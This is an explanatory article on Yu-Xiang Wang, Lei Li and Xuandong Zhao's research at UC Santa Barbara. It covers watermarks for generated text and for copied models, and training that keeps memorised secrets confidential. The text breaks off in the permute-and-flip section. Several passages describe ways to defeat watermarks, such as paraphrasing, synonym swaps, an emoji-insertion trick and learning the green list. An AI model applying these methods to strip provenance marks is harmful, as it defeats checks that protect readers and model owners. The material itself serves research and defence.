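# Yu-Xiang Wang, Lei Li and Xuandong Zhao: their joint research on trustworthy language models

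## The three researchers and the Santa Barbara dissertation

Yu-Xiang Wang, Lei Li and Xuandong Zhao are computer scientists who worked together at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), on the trustworthiness of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Wang and Li were professors there, and Zhao was their joint doctoral student. He began in 2019 and finished in June 2024 with the dissertation *Empowering Responsible Use of Large Language Models*, which collects five papers he wrote with both of them. Four of the papers concern watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output that the holder of a secret key can detect. The fifth concerns private details, such as social security numbers, that a model may memorise from its training text.

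### Two advisers from different fields

Wang is a theorist by training. He received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department in 2017, spent a year at Amazon's AI laboratory and joined UCSB in 2018. He describes his work as developing provable and practical methods in his profile at the university's Center for Responsible Machine Learning, which he co-directed. His long-standing subjects include estimating trends from noisy data, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that any one record in a dataset only slightly changes the distribution of an algorithm's output.

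His students mostly worked on the same things. His laboratory's page, *Scalable Statistical Machine Learning (S2ML) Lab @ UC San Diego*, lists former doctoral students who studied online learning, privacy accounting, dynamic pricing and the theory of deep learning. Zhao's is the only entry among them that mentions generative AI. Even in August 2024, Wang's biography in the abstract of a joint tutorial, *Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2024), listed differential privacy and reinforcement learning as his latest pursuits and left out watermarking, though the text may have been old.

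Li came from industry and natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. He too had a Carnegie Mellon doctorate, and he had been the founding director of the AI Lab at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. According to his university profile, UC Santa Barbara's *Lei Li*, he led the development of a machine translation system and of Xiaomingbot, which automatically wrote sports news from the 2016 Olympics onwards. He also led work on a system that checked 20 million videos a day for duplicates and infringements. The research interests in that profile did not yet include privacy or watermarks, but by 2023 his own homepage, *Lei Li*, mentioned both.

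Li came to Santa Barbara in the summer of 2021, as Convergence, the engineering college's magazine, reported later that year. Zhao had already been there for almost two years, but the joint supervision cannot have begun before Li arrived. Li listed Zhao on his group's *People* page as "Co-advised with Yu-Xiang Wang".

The fullest account of what each adviser contributed is in the acknowledgements of Zhao's dissertation. Zhao writes that he struggled with theoretical research early on and that Wang's patience got him through it. He also credits Wang with high standards and with the mathematical rigour that brought many projects to a result. He says Li had an instinct for which problems mattered, worked late into the night with the students before conference deadlines, and pushed him to write better and to present his research in public. Both advisers let him choose his subjects, and he writes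 that their supervision prepared him to think "both theoretically and empirically".

This account comes from a grateful student, in a genre that leaves little room for complaint, and it does not show who had which idea in which paper. But the papers do look like the product of such a pairing, because most of them combine a theorem with experiments on ordinary language tasks.

### From separate papers to joint ones

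Zhao first published with Wang and Li separately, and the two papers have almost nothing in common. *An Optimal Reduction of TV-Denoising to Adaptive Online Learning* (Baby, Zhao and Wang, 2021) studies a statistical problem unrelated to language. The task is to recover a curve from $n$ noisy measurements when the curve's total variation (the sum of all its rises and falls) is at most $C_n$. The paper connects this task to online learning, in which an algorithm must predict each value before seeing it. Its algorithm takes about $n \log n$ steps and does not need to know $C_n$ in advance. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm's total squared error is about $n^{1/3}C_n^{2/3}$, close to the best any method can guarantee.

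The first paper with Li, in March 2022, was an engineering paper on sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that let a search program find sentences with similar meanings. *Compressing Sentence Representation for Semantic Retrieval via Homomorphic Projective Distillation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2022) used distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs, to make a small model imitate a large one. With 128 numbers per sentence instead of 1,024, search ran 8.2 times faster and used an eighth of the memory, but its score for ranking the right match near the top fell from 0.67 to 0.61.

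Two months later the three published together for the first time. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) introduced Confidentially Redacted Training, a method that adapts ideas from differential privacy to stop language models from memorising secrets. *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP* (2022) followed in October and describes how a model's owner can recognise a stolen copy. The thief copies the model by distillation, which Zhao and Li had used seven months earlier to build a better search tool.

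Both papers predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. The watermarking paper is about protecting paid services that label text, for instance by sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and does not address machine-written essays. The paper behind the dissertation's first watermark for AI-written text appeared in June 2023, according to the *Xuandong Zhao* page of the computer science bibliography DBLP. ChatGPT may well have drawn the three towards detecting machine-written text, but they were already working together on trustworthiness before its release.

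Zhao also kept publishing with each adviser separately. The dissertation lists sixteen publications from Zhao's doctoral years. Seven have both advisers as coauthors, four have only Li, two have only Wang, and three have neither.

### How a language model writes, and where a watermark goes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 of them or more. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The standard formula turns the logit $\ell_t[v]$ of token $v$ at position $t$ into a probability:

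$$p_t[v] = \frac{\exp(\ell_t[v])}{\sum_{i \in V} \exp(\ell_t[i])}$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. Suppose there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The rule that then picks the next token is the decoder. One common decoder draws at random with exactly these probabilities, and another always takes the top token. The chosen token joins the text, and the computation starts again for the next position.

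A text watermark intervenes at this point by adjusting the logits or steering the random draw in a pattern that depends on a secret key. The change is too slight for a reader to notice. Zhao's Unigram-Watermark, for example, raises the logits of a secret portion of the vocabulary.

In the dissertation Zhao defines a watermarking scheme as two algorithms. The first takes a model and returns an altered model together with a detection key. The second takes the key and a piece of text and returns 1 for "marked" or 0 for "not marked". Four requirements go with them:

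- At every position, the altered model's probabilities for the next token must stay within a fixed distance of the original's. This is the quality requirement.
- The detector must rarely flag text that has nothing to do with the key.
- It must rarely miss text that the altered model wrote.
- Anyone who wants to turn a flagged text into an unflagged one must insert, delete or replace at least a certain number of tokens. That number measures the scheme's edit robustness.

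A stronger tilt is easier to detect and harder to edit away, but it moves the text further from what the model would otherwise have written.

### Two kinds of error

A watermark detector makes a Type I error when it flags a text that has no watermark, and a Type II error when it misses a text that has one. The false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked texts that the detector flags. The true positive rate is the share of watermarked texts that it flags, so every Type II error lowers this rate.

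Watermarking allows an unusually strong guarantee about false positives. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field that Wang and Li co-wrote, requires the bound on the false positive rate to hold for any fixed text. The probability comes from the random choice of key, not from the choice of text, so the bound needs no assumption about how people write. A detector whose error rate holds only for typical prose might flag some groups of writers more than others. But once an owner has settled on a key, a given essay either triggers the detector or does not, and rerunning the test will not clear an author whose essay was wrongly flagged.

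Whether a detector misses a watermark depends on the text as well as the scheme. If the prompt leaves only one possible answer, the model cannot vary its tokens to embed a watermark. This is why detection theorems usually guarantee success only for text with enough randomness, and why short factual answers are hard to watermark.

### Watermarks and AI-text classifiers

An alternative to watermarking is a classifier that tries to detect whether a machine wrote a finished text. Some classifiers are trained on human and machine writing. Others use statistical signs, such as how predictable each token is to a language model. *Watermarking for AI Content Detection* (2025), another survey, describes such methods as reactive and watermarking as proactive, since the signal is added while the model generates the text.

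A classifier is meant to distinguish machine-written text from human writing in general, while a watermark detector tests only whether one particular marked model produced the text. The detector therefore can't identify text from unmarked models, a large gap in its coverage that a classifier is at least designed to fill.

After-the-fact detectors have not worked well. Zhao and colleagues report that these detectors' error rates come from tests on limited datasets and are typically no lower than one in a thousand. At that rate, a university that checked 100,000 honest essays would accuse about a hundred honest students. Zhao's dissertation also cites evidence that known detectors are biased against people who write English as a second language. Zhao and colleagues build watermarks themselves, so their comparisons should be read with some caution, but OpenAI withdrew its own classifier because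 of low accuracy, even though it had good reason to want the classifier to work.

Zhao goes further in the dissertation and writes that watermarks can essentially prove the origin of a text, whereas classifiers only predict it. This claim is too strong. A low false positive rate means that text without a watermark is rarely flagged by accident, but, as the later survey points out, it doesn't protect against an attacker who deliberately forges the watermark to get a text flagged. Editing can also remove a real watermark, for example when another model paraphrases the text.

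### Differential privacy

Take two datasets that differ in a single record, run the same randomised algorithm on each, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of its output. The algorithm is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr_P[S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr_Q[S] + \delta.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely, so someone who sees the result learns very little about whether that person's record was in the data.

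The inequality applies naturally to the work on memorised secrets, but it also appears in the watermarking work, where it measures how far a watermark moves a model from its original behaviour. Zhao wants the marked model to be nearly indistinguishable from the unmarked one. Some researchers had argued that detection must fail once machine text becomes indistinguishable from human text. Zhao replies, crediting earlier authors, that the closeness holds for each token separately, and that over many tokens the tiny differences add up, so the holder of the key can detect them.

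### What went into the dissertation

Wang and Li co-chaired the dissertation committee. Its other members were Dawn Song of UC Berkeley and Prabhanjan Ananth, a Santa Barbara colleague. Ananth's field is classical and post-quantum cryptography, according to UCSB Computer Science's *Undergraduate Advising, Fall 2021* (2021). Ananth also co-authored the Unigram-Watermark paper.

The dissertation's three parts run roughly backwards in time. Part I covers watermarking generated text. Its chapters are Unigram-Watermark, from the 2023 paper "Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text", and a watermark for a decoder called permute-and-flip, from a February 2024 paper. Part II covers protecting models from theft. It combines the October 2022 paper, on models that label text, with "Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking" (2023), which extends the idea to models that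 generate text. Part III's only chapter, on protecting private training data, is the first paper the three wrote together.

In his introduction, Zhao places this work within "AI safety, security, and privacy" and cites the White House's 2023 executive order on AI and that year's AI Safety Summit. He lists the dangers as fake news, fraud, copyright infringement and leaks of personal data. Little of the work concerns the risk that a powerful system will escape human control, which is what some people mean by "AI safety".

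Two of the seven papers Zhao wrote with both advisers appear in the publication list but not as chapters. One shows how to remove invisible watermarks from images. The other, "Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking for Large Language Models" (2024), is about jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce what its safety training should prevent. Both papers present attacks, while every chapter of the dissertation proposes a defence. The reason for leaving them out may simply be authorship, since Zhao shares first authorship of both but is the sole first author of all five papers that became chapters.

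## Protecting training data and tracing stolen models

### Masking secrets, then training with noise

The first paper the three wrote together deals with a known weakness of language models. Attackers can sometimes recover names and addresses word for word from a model's training text by querying the model. One standard remedy is to redact such details before training, but automatic filters miss some of them and nobody can check a huge corpus by hand. The other, differential privacy, protects every sentence equally, although most contain nothing confidential, and often makes the model noticeably worse.

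Zhao and colleagues proposed a narrower guarantee, which they call confidentiality. Suppose one model is trained on a dataset that contains a secret, and another on the same dataset with the secret replaced by a blank mask. Training keeps the secret confidential if the two models are nearly indistinguishable, in the same $(\epsilon, \delta)$ sense as in differential privacy. An attacker may still learn that somebody typed a social security number into a chat, but will learn very little about the number itself.

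Their method, Confidentially Redacted Training, has three steps:

1. A program looks for repeated sentences and puts a mask in place of every copy after the first.
2. A filter masks whatever it recognises as confidential.
3. The remaining text goes into two piles. Sentences that contain a mask, and any that a second, more suspicious filter flags, form the private pile. The model trains normally on the other pile. On the private pile it trains with noise: the algorithm limits how far any one example can move the model and adds random disturbance to each update.

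Training adds noise even for sentences whose secrets have already been masked, because the guarantee compares a secret that the filter missed with a masked version of it. If training on the masked version added no noise, the difference in treatment would itself reveal the secret.

The noisy step alone protects each secret to the level $\epsilon$. When the filter catches a secret, the two datasets become identical and the protection is perfect. Now suppose that the attacker does not know the secret in advance, and that the filter misses a share $\gamma$ of such secrets. The combined protection is then

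$$\epsilon' = \log\left(1 + \gamma(e^{\epsilon} - 1)\right),$$

which is roughly $\gamma\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is small. This is why even an imperfect filter strengthens the guarantee. With $\epsilon = 1$ and a filter that misses 10%, the formula gives about 0.16. Zhao and colleagues report 0.12, probably because they hold $\delta$ fixed while the filter also shrinks $\delta$. Leaving $\delta$ aside, the secret could make an outcome 2.7 times as likely without the filter, and only about 1.13 times as likely with it.

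The improvement is an average over secrets, though, and a particular secret that slips past the filter is still protected only at the original $\epsilon$. The theorem also adds the suspicious filter's miss rate to $\delta$. That filter missed nothing in a hand check of 200 examples, but a check that small can't rule out a miss rate of 1%, which is over a hundred times the $\delta$ of 0.00008 in the experiments. An owner who doesn't trust the suspicious filter can train on everything with noise, but this lowers the model's quality further.

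The tests used two sets of dialogues. MultiWOZ 2.2 has more than 10,000 conversations that crowd-workers wrote, and its secrets include telephone and reference numbers. CustomerSim has 10,000 simulated customer-service chats with invented names, addresses and tracking numbers. The team trained a six-layer version of GPT-2 and a one-layer LSTM on each set. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads text in sequence.

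In the main attack, the attacker received 1,000 secrets from the training data mixed with 1,000 random strings of similar form, and guessed that the strings to which the model assigned the highest probability were real. The guesses were right about 50% of the time against Confidentially Redacted Training, no better than chance, even when the filter missed half the secrets. The attack worked better against models trained with the same filter but no noise as soon as the filter began to miss secrets. The same was true of selective differential privacy, an earlier method that adds noise only where a filter has flagged something sensitive.

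A second attack planted sentences containing random six-digit numbers in the training data, 20 copies of each, and measured how strongly the model preferred the planted numbers to others. The new method reduced this preference almost to zero. Removing duplicates should eliminate 19 of the 20 copies, so that step may explain the result as much as the noise does.

The increase in perplexity is harder to determine because Zhao and colleagues plot perplexity without giving a table. They describe the GPT-2 result as close to that of ordinary training. The LSTM was far weaker to begin with, with perplexities in the hundreds on MultiWOZ, compared with tens for GPT-2. The clearest gain over fully noisy training of GPT-2 is a much smaller $\epsilon$.

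### A signal that a copied classifier inherits

The next two papers are about protecting the model itself. A company that sells access to a model can keep its parameters (the numbers set during training) private, but a customer can still copy the model by distillation. In *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, Yang, Dang and Chang (2019) found that distillation removed older watermarks, because the marks were independent of the task the model had learned and the copy learned only the task.

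Distillation-Resistant Watermarking puts the mark into the answers, so that a thief who learns from the answers learns the mark too. It adapts an earlier technique for image classifiers. The owner chooses one target class, such as "negative" for film reviews. A secret function $g$ turns each input $x$ into a number between 0 and 1, using a single token of the input. If the model gives the target class a probability $\hat{p}$, the service replaces it with

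$$\hat{y} = \frac{\hat{p} + a\left(1 + \cos(f\,g(x))\right)}{1 + 2a},$$

where $a$ is the strength of the mark and $f$ a secret frequency. The other classes absorb the opposite change. The probability now rises and falls in a regular wave as $g(x)$ increases, but only someone with the key can put the inputs in the right order to see it. To test a suspect, the owner sends it inputs, sorts its answers by $g(x)$ and checks whether one frequency, $f$, stands out from the background.

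Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on the harm to accuracy. For two classes, if the service marks a share $\tau$ of inputs and returns the more probable label, then on average over keys

$$\text{accuracy with mark} \ge \text{accuracy without} - \tau(0.5 + a)\Pr[0.5 - a \le \hat{p} \le 0.5 + a].$$

The wave can change the answer only where the model was unsure. In the experiments $a$ was 0.2 and $\tau$ was 0.5, so if a tenth of inputs had probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, the loss could not exceed 3.5 percentage points. The bound is loose because it treats every answer in that range as becoming wrong. It assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate, meaning that answers with a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time.

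The four tasks were judging film reviews, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, labelling parts of speech and finding names. For each task, the team trained 10 copies of the marked model and 20 innocent models, 10 of which were copies of an unmarked version. Those 10 make a good control because a detector that measured only similarity would flag them too. The detector ranked every marked copy above every innocent model, for a mean average precision of 100%. Signal strength was above 16 for the marked copies and below 5 for the innocent models. A competing method that compares models' outputs directly scored 100% on the first two tasks but only 40% to 84% on the others.

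On film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 92.5% when the service returned probabilities and the user took the top label. It fell to 88.4% when the service drew a label at random from those probabilities. Copies trained on the random labels reached 91.3%, making them more accurate than the labels customers received, presumably because training averaged out the noise. Zhao and colleagues still recommend returning only labels, since a thief who sees the full probabilities can erase the mark. They also acknowledge that detection works less well when the thief makes few queries or when marked answers form a small part of the copy's training data.

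### Ginsew: the same idea for generated text

*Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking* (Zhao, Wang and Li, 2023) extended the method to models that generate text. By then a Stanford group had reported imitating ChatGPT for $600 in query fees. Zhao and colleagues argued that a company that charged a fair price would invite competitors to copy its model cheaply, so it would have to charge far more than the service cost to run. They also pointed to a theoretical reason why copying is cheap. A learner needs on the order of $1/r^2$ raw examples to come within an error $r$ of the best achievable result, but only about $1/r$ when another model supplies the answers.

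Because a text generator has no single class to mark, Ginsew ("generative invisible sequence watermarking") splits the vocabulary at random into two equal groups. At each step it adds up the first group's token probabilities and applies the earlier formula to the total, while the second group's total moves the opposite way. It then rescales the token probabilities in each group to match the group's new total. With $a = 0.2$, a group that started at 50% ends up between 36% and 64%, depending on the second token of the input. The text changes only slightly. In one example in Zhao's dissertation, "because life is not about things" becomes "because life isn't about things".

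Much as before, an arbitrator with access to the suspect model feeds it a set of inputs, which can include the thief's original queries if the owner stored them. At every step the arbitrator records how much probability the model assigns to the first group, drops the low values, and looks for a peak at the secret frequency. A signal-to-noise ratio above 5 counts as evidence of copying. Text alone can be enough. It gave a ratio of 8.35 in one translation test, though the signal was weaker than with probabilities.

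The tests covered German-to-English translation and writing the last sentence of a five-sentence story. In the table, BLEU and ROUGE-L measure overlap with a human-written answer, and higher scores are better. Detection scores are again mean average precision, here over 20 copies and 30 models that are not copies. The last two columns give detection scores after an attacker randomly replaced words with synonyms.

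| Test | Quality, original model | Quality with Ginsew | Ginsew detection | Ginsew after swaps | Best earlier method after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (IWSLT14) | BLEU 34.6 | 34.2 | 100% | 87.7% | 68.5% |
| Translation (WMT14) | BLEU 30.8 | 30.6 | 100% | 86.9% | 63.1% |
| Stories (ROCStories) | ROUGE-L 16.5 | 16.1 | 100% | 93.2% | 64.2% |

The earlier methods hid their marks in the choice of synonyms, so this attack somewhat favored Ginsew. Detection was perfect for copies with four or six layers on each side of the network (one side reads, the other writes). With two layers, it fell to 64% on translation and 54% on stories, perhaps because such small models could not learn the signal. Detection was reliable when at least half the copy's training data carried the mark.

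The perfect ranking of 50 models is encouraging, but only 30 of them were not copies, too few to establish the very low false positive rate needed to accuse someone of theft. The models were also small and are now old. BERT, the classifier in the second paper, dates from 2018 and has 110 million parameters. The generators in the third paper used the "base" size of the original 2017 Transformer. Recent experiments on the same question use teachers (the models being copied) more than a hundred times the size of BERT.

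### Whether watermarks survive distillation in larger models

Later researchers have mostly studied watermarks designed to identify text and asked whether a student model picks them up by accident. They call a mark that passes to the student "radioactive". In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from a 9-billion-parameter teacher. They tested Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text and KGW, which favours a changing "green" list of tokens. Zhao's dissertation thanks both Pan and Liu as collaborators.

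How well the student inherited the mark depended on how many neighbouring tokens the pattern involved. When the favoured tokens were the same everywhere, the evidence for the mark was overwhelming. When they depended on the two preceding tokens, KGW was still easy to detect in a million tokens of the student's text, but SynthID-Text was undetectable. With three preceding tokens, neither could be detected. A student learns which tokens are favoured after a given phrase only if it sees that phrase often, and longer phrases are rarer. Ginsew's wave depends on one token of the input and stays the same for the whole answer, which ought to make it easier to inherit, though these experiments did not test that.

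Pan and colleagues also found that a thief can completely remove an inherited mark. With their most effective removal method, the student's benchmark scores either improved or fell by less than 5%. When one student learned from several teachers, the teachers' marks interfered with each other even if no one tried to remove them.

The later results are better against a thief who takes no such steps. In *MarkTune* (2025), a student of the same size as its teacher kept most of the signal. The true positive rate fell from 98.2% to 91.6%, but the experiment did not cover smaller students. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three watermarks passed reliably to a 3-billion-parameter student. However, that test required access to the student's predictions on the text it had trained on, which a company would seldom have if its rival were secretive. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the detector needed only the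 students' text. It flagged 79% and 81% of texts from students of two marked teachers, and just over 1% from students of unmarked ones.

The largest of these tests came from Meta in October 2026, when copying had become a serious commercial worry and Anthropic had begun to watermark text from new Claude models. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 student models on mathematical reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter teacher model. Their detector calculates how a small, clean model would have to change to make a suspect model's text more likely. It removes the changes that ordinary unmarked models have in common, then checks whether the rest matches the owner's key better than it matches decoy keys. With 999 decoys, a model that had not been trained on the marked text would match the owner's key best only once in a thousand times.

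At that false positive rate, the detector caught 79% of students when the watermark used the shortest window of tokens tested, and 45% with the longest. The previous method, which counts favoured tokens, caught 29% and 1.3% respectively. Compressing the student or training it further by reinforcement learning left detection intact, but additional ordinary training on clean text weakened it. Chang and colleagues assume by default that the thief does not know about the watermark, so their results don't overturn Pan and colleagues' finding about deliberate removal.

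Other researchers have developed watermarks that do not rely on word choice. *Asking Back* (2026) places the mark in how a model conducts a conversation, and 63 student models of a 70-billion-parameter teacher picked it up with a "relative fidelity" of 45% to 89%, depending on the model family. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) covers a case that neither Distillation-Resistant Watermarking nor Ginsew was built for, in which the student is trained only on the teacher's scores, not on its text. A mark can also pass through these scores, and it remains detectable after further training, though targeted removal weakens it.

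## Marking generated text so that it can be detected

Ginsew and its predecessor help an owner recognise a copied model. After ChatGPT appeared, a more common problem was telling whether an essay or article came from a particular model. For this task, the detector has only the text and the key, and someone may have edited the text.

### A green list and a red list

The group's answer was Unigram-Watermark, which Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, describe in three steps:

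1. The owner uses a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a share $\gamma$ of all tokens, usually half, and the split never changes.
2. Each time the model computes its logits, the program adds a bonus $\delta$ to every green token. The decoder then picks a token in the usual way.
3. To test a text $y$ of $n$ tokens, the owner counts its green tokens, $|y|_G$, and computes

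$$z = \frac{|y|_G - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Text unrelated to the key has a $z$ of 0 on average over keys. A high $z$, for instance above 6, counts as evidence of the watermark.

The main experiments used $\delta = 2$, which is a large bonus. In the earlier example of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, if only the second is green, its probability rises from 24% to 71%. The bonus makes little difference when the model is almost certain of a red token.

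Unigram-Watermark simplifies KGW, the scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). KGW makes a new green list at every position by feeding the key and the preceding token into a scrambling function, which makes it more fragile than Unigram-Watermark. Suppose an editor changes "the old house" to "the big house". The detector must check "big" against the list that follows "the", and "house" against the list that follows "big" instead of "old", so one edit can turn two green tokens red. If the list depends on $k$ preceding tokens, one edit can spoil $k+1$.

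With $n = 200$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and a threshold of 6, a text with 160 green tokens scores $60/\sqrt{50} \approx 8.5$. Under Unigram-Watermark, an attacker who replaces 17 green tokens with red ones leaves 143 and lowers the score to 6.08, so the detector still flags the text. An eighteenth replacement lowers the score to 5.94, and the text is no longer flagged. Under KGW, nine replacements could be enough. These are worst cases, in which the attacker knows the lists. Someone who replaced tokens blindly would often replace red ones or put in new green ones, and would need about 59 replacements on average to defeat Unigram-Watermark.

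Zhao and colleagues also give a general formula for how much edits can lower the score, but it is missing a factor of $1/\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}$, which is 2 in this example. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2024) repeat the error in the version they published under the same title at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. According to the printed formula, the score after 18 edits could not fall below 6.9. Restoring the factor does not change the main conclusion that the number of edits the watermark can survive grows in proportion to the length of the text.

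### The guarantees and their assumptions

The quality guarantee limits how far the bonus can move the model's probabilities at any one position. If $p$ is the original distribution of the next token and $\hat{p}$ the marked one, then for every key and prompt

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{p}\,\|\,p) \le \min\{\delta,\ \delta^2/8\},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The proof borrows from differential privacy. It also shows that no token's probability can change by more than a factor of $e^\delta$. In their conference slides, Zhao, Ananth and colleagues call the marked and original models "indistinguishable", but with $\delta = 2$ that factor is 7.4. A smaller bonus would fit the word better and be harder to detect. In one set of tests, reducing $\delta$ from 2 to 1 cut the share of marked texts scoring above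 6 from 99.8% to 57.6%.

The guarantee against false positives covers any text written independently of the key, but it weakens when tokens repeat. For example, a text that only repeats "goal" a hundred times is either all green or all red. Even without repeats, the proven bound is too loose to use on short texts. To guarantee a false positive rate of 1%, it requires a threshold above 29, but a 200-token text made entirely of green tokens scores only 14.1. The threshold of 6 comes from experiments, in which no unmarked text exceeded it. Zhao and colleagues also offer a variant that counts each distinct token once and sets its threshold by a large-sample approximation. On 6,200 unmarked texts, its false positive rate was close to the intended one.

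The detection guarantee requires two further assumptions. The first is the usual one that the text is random enough, which fails if someone asks the model to write the alphabet 200 times. The second, called homophily in the paper, is that favouring green tokens now will not make them rarer later. This fails if a prompt asks the model to name a colour and then write a poem about it without using the name. If both assumptions hold, the expected score of a marked text of $n$ tokens grows with $\sqrt{n}$, and the chance of missing it shrinks exponentially with $n$.

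### Paraphrasing tests

The main tests used LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, and texts cut to 200 tokens. For OpenGen, the model continued passages from Wikipedia, and for LFQA it answered questions from Reddit. The attacks used ChatGPT, DIPPER (a paraphrasing model, run at two settings) and BART, which summarised the text. The table gives the share of marked texts detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

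| Attack | OpenGen, Unigram | OpenGen, KGW | LFQA, Unigram | LFQA, KGW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 86.6% | 56.5% | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| DIPPER | 72.9% | 38.6% | 63.9% | 37.2% |
| DIPPER, more varied | 77.7% | 49.0% | 69.3% | 43.2% |
| BART | 59.0% | 34.2% | 65.6% | 45.7% |

Unigram-Watermark did better against every attack, but it missed more than half of the Reddit answers after ChatGPT had rewritten them. The detection rate on this task varied widely with the model. It was 85.4% with LLaMA-13B and 69.7% with LLaMA-65B, which was tested on only 100 texts.

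Crowd workers rated the quality of 100 marked and 100 unmarked texts on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.665 for the marked texts and 3.660 for the unmarked ones. The sample is too small to rule out a difference of a tenth of a point, but it would have shown a large loss of quality.

### Can an outsider learn the list?

The main objection to a fixed split is that an attacker who collects enough marked text can work out which tokens are green. Zhao and colleagues accept that this is a bigger problem for their scheme than for KGW. They reply that the watermark's ability to survive edits matters most in practice, that a useful attack is harder than it seems, and that the owner can change the list periodically.

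They tested the second point by attacking the watermark themselves. They collected 0.7 million tokens from a marked LLaMA-13B and labelled a token green if it was at least as common there as in human answers to the same prompts. The labels' F1 score, which combines missed and wrongly labelled tokens, was 0.755. Calling every token green would have scored about 0.67. However, the rule also labels green any token that appears in neither collection, so the score is a poor measure of how well the attacker labelled the common words, which matter most.

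The simulated attacker then replaced green words with red synonyms from a thesaurus. The AUC, the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, fell from 1.000 to 0.940 with the estimated list and to 0.841 with the true one, while perplexity rose from 45 to about 190. This damage to the prose is weak evidence of safety today, because a current language model could probably avoid a list of words with far less damage than a thesaurus program. The test also did not cover forgery, which is easy for anyone who knows the list.

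Later evidence supports the objection. The detector in *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026), which is meant for third parties, recognised Unigram text with an AUC of at least 0.999. Detecting the mark is easier than recovering the list, but this result shows how visible a fixed split is. Wang compares watermarks in *Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)* (2025), prepared for a course at UC San Diego, and notes that a list that depends on more preceding tokens is harder to learn but survives fewer edits. He enters "n.a." under security for both schemes.

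A student can defeat KGW completely by asking the model to put an emoji between every two words of an essay and then deleting the emojis. KGW's green lists depended on the deleted emojis, so its detector can't find the watermark. Unigram-Watermark still works because its green list doesn't depend on neighbouring tokens.

### The permute-and-flip decoder

Green lists change what the model is likely to write. The next project, *Permute-and-Flip* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2024; ICLR 2025), instead hid the watermark in the random draw and used a different decoder, taken from differential privacy. Ryan McKenna and Daniel Sheldon had devised it in 2020 to choose the best of several options without revealing much about the private data used to score them. The older method for that task, the exponential mechanism, uses the same formula as ordinary sampling from a language model.

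At each position the decoder shuffles the vocabulary and goes through it in order. For each token $v$ it flips a coin that lands heads with probability

$$\exp\left(\frac{\ell_t[v] - \max_i \ell_t[i]}{T}\right),$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. The first token to get heads joins the text. The token with the highest logit always gets heads, so the search always ends.

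With two tokens, a logit gap of 3 and a temperature of 1, the worse token comes first in half of all shuffles, and its coin then lands heads about 5% of the time. Permute-and-flip therefore picks it 2.5% of the time, compared with 4.7% for ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling is equivalent to putting a failed token back into the pool, where it may be drawn again, whereas permute-and-flip tries the worse token at most once.

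This improvement does not reduce logit stability. If no logit moves by more than $d$, the logarithm of each token's probability moves by at most $2d/T$, just as in ordinary sampling. Always taking the top token lacks this stability, since a tiny change in the logits can change which token is on top. McKenna and Sheldon had already proved that permute-and-flip never has a lower expected logit than ordinary sampling at the same temperature, and that no equally stable rule beats it in every case. Early versions of the paper call this stability "robustness", but it concerns disturbances to the logits, for instance from poisoned training data, and does not help a watermark survive editing.

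### Hiding the watermark in the noise

Permute-and-flip is equivalent to adding independent random noise from an exponential distribution to each token's $\ell_t[v]/T$ and choosing the token with the highest total, a form that suits watermarking. Ordinary sampling works the same way with noise from a Gumbel distribution. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with OpenAI, used that fact in 2022 to design the Gumbel watermark, which replaces the random noise with numbers computed from a secret key and the last few tokens.

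To anyone without the key, each choice looks like an ordinary random draw. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that, averaged over keys, the probabilities are exactly those of the unmarked model. But for a fixed key, the same logits after the same few tokens always lead to the same choice, so *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) points out that the owner has to rotate keys to keep the outputs varied. Unigram-Watermark instead distorts the probabilities slightly, but limits the distortion for every key.

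The permute-and-flip watermark computes a number $r_t(v)$ between 0 and 1 for each token from the key and the last $m$ tokens, and uses $-\log r_t(v)$ as the exponential noise. The chosen token tends to have a lot of noise in its favour. The detector recomputes the numbers and adds up

$$\sum_{t=m+1}^{n} -\log r_t(y_t).$$

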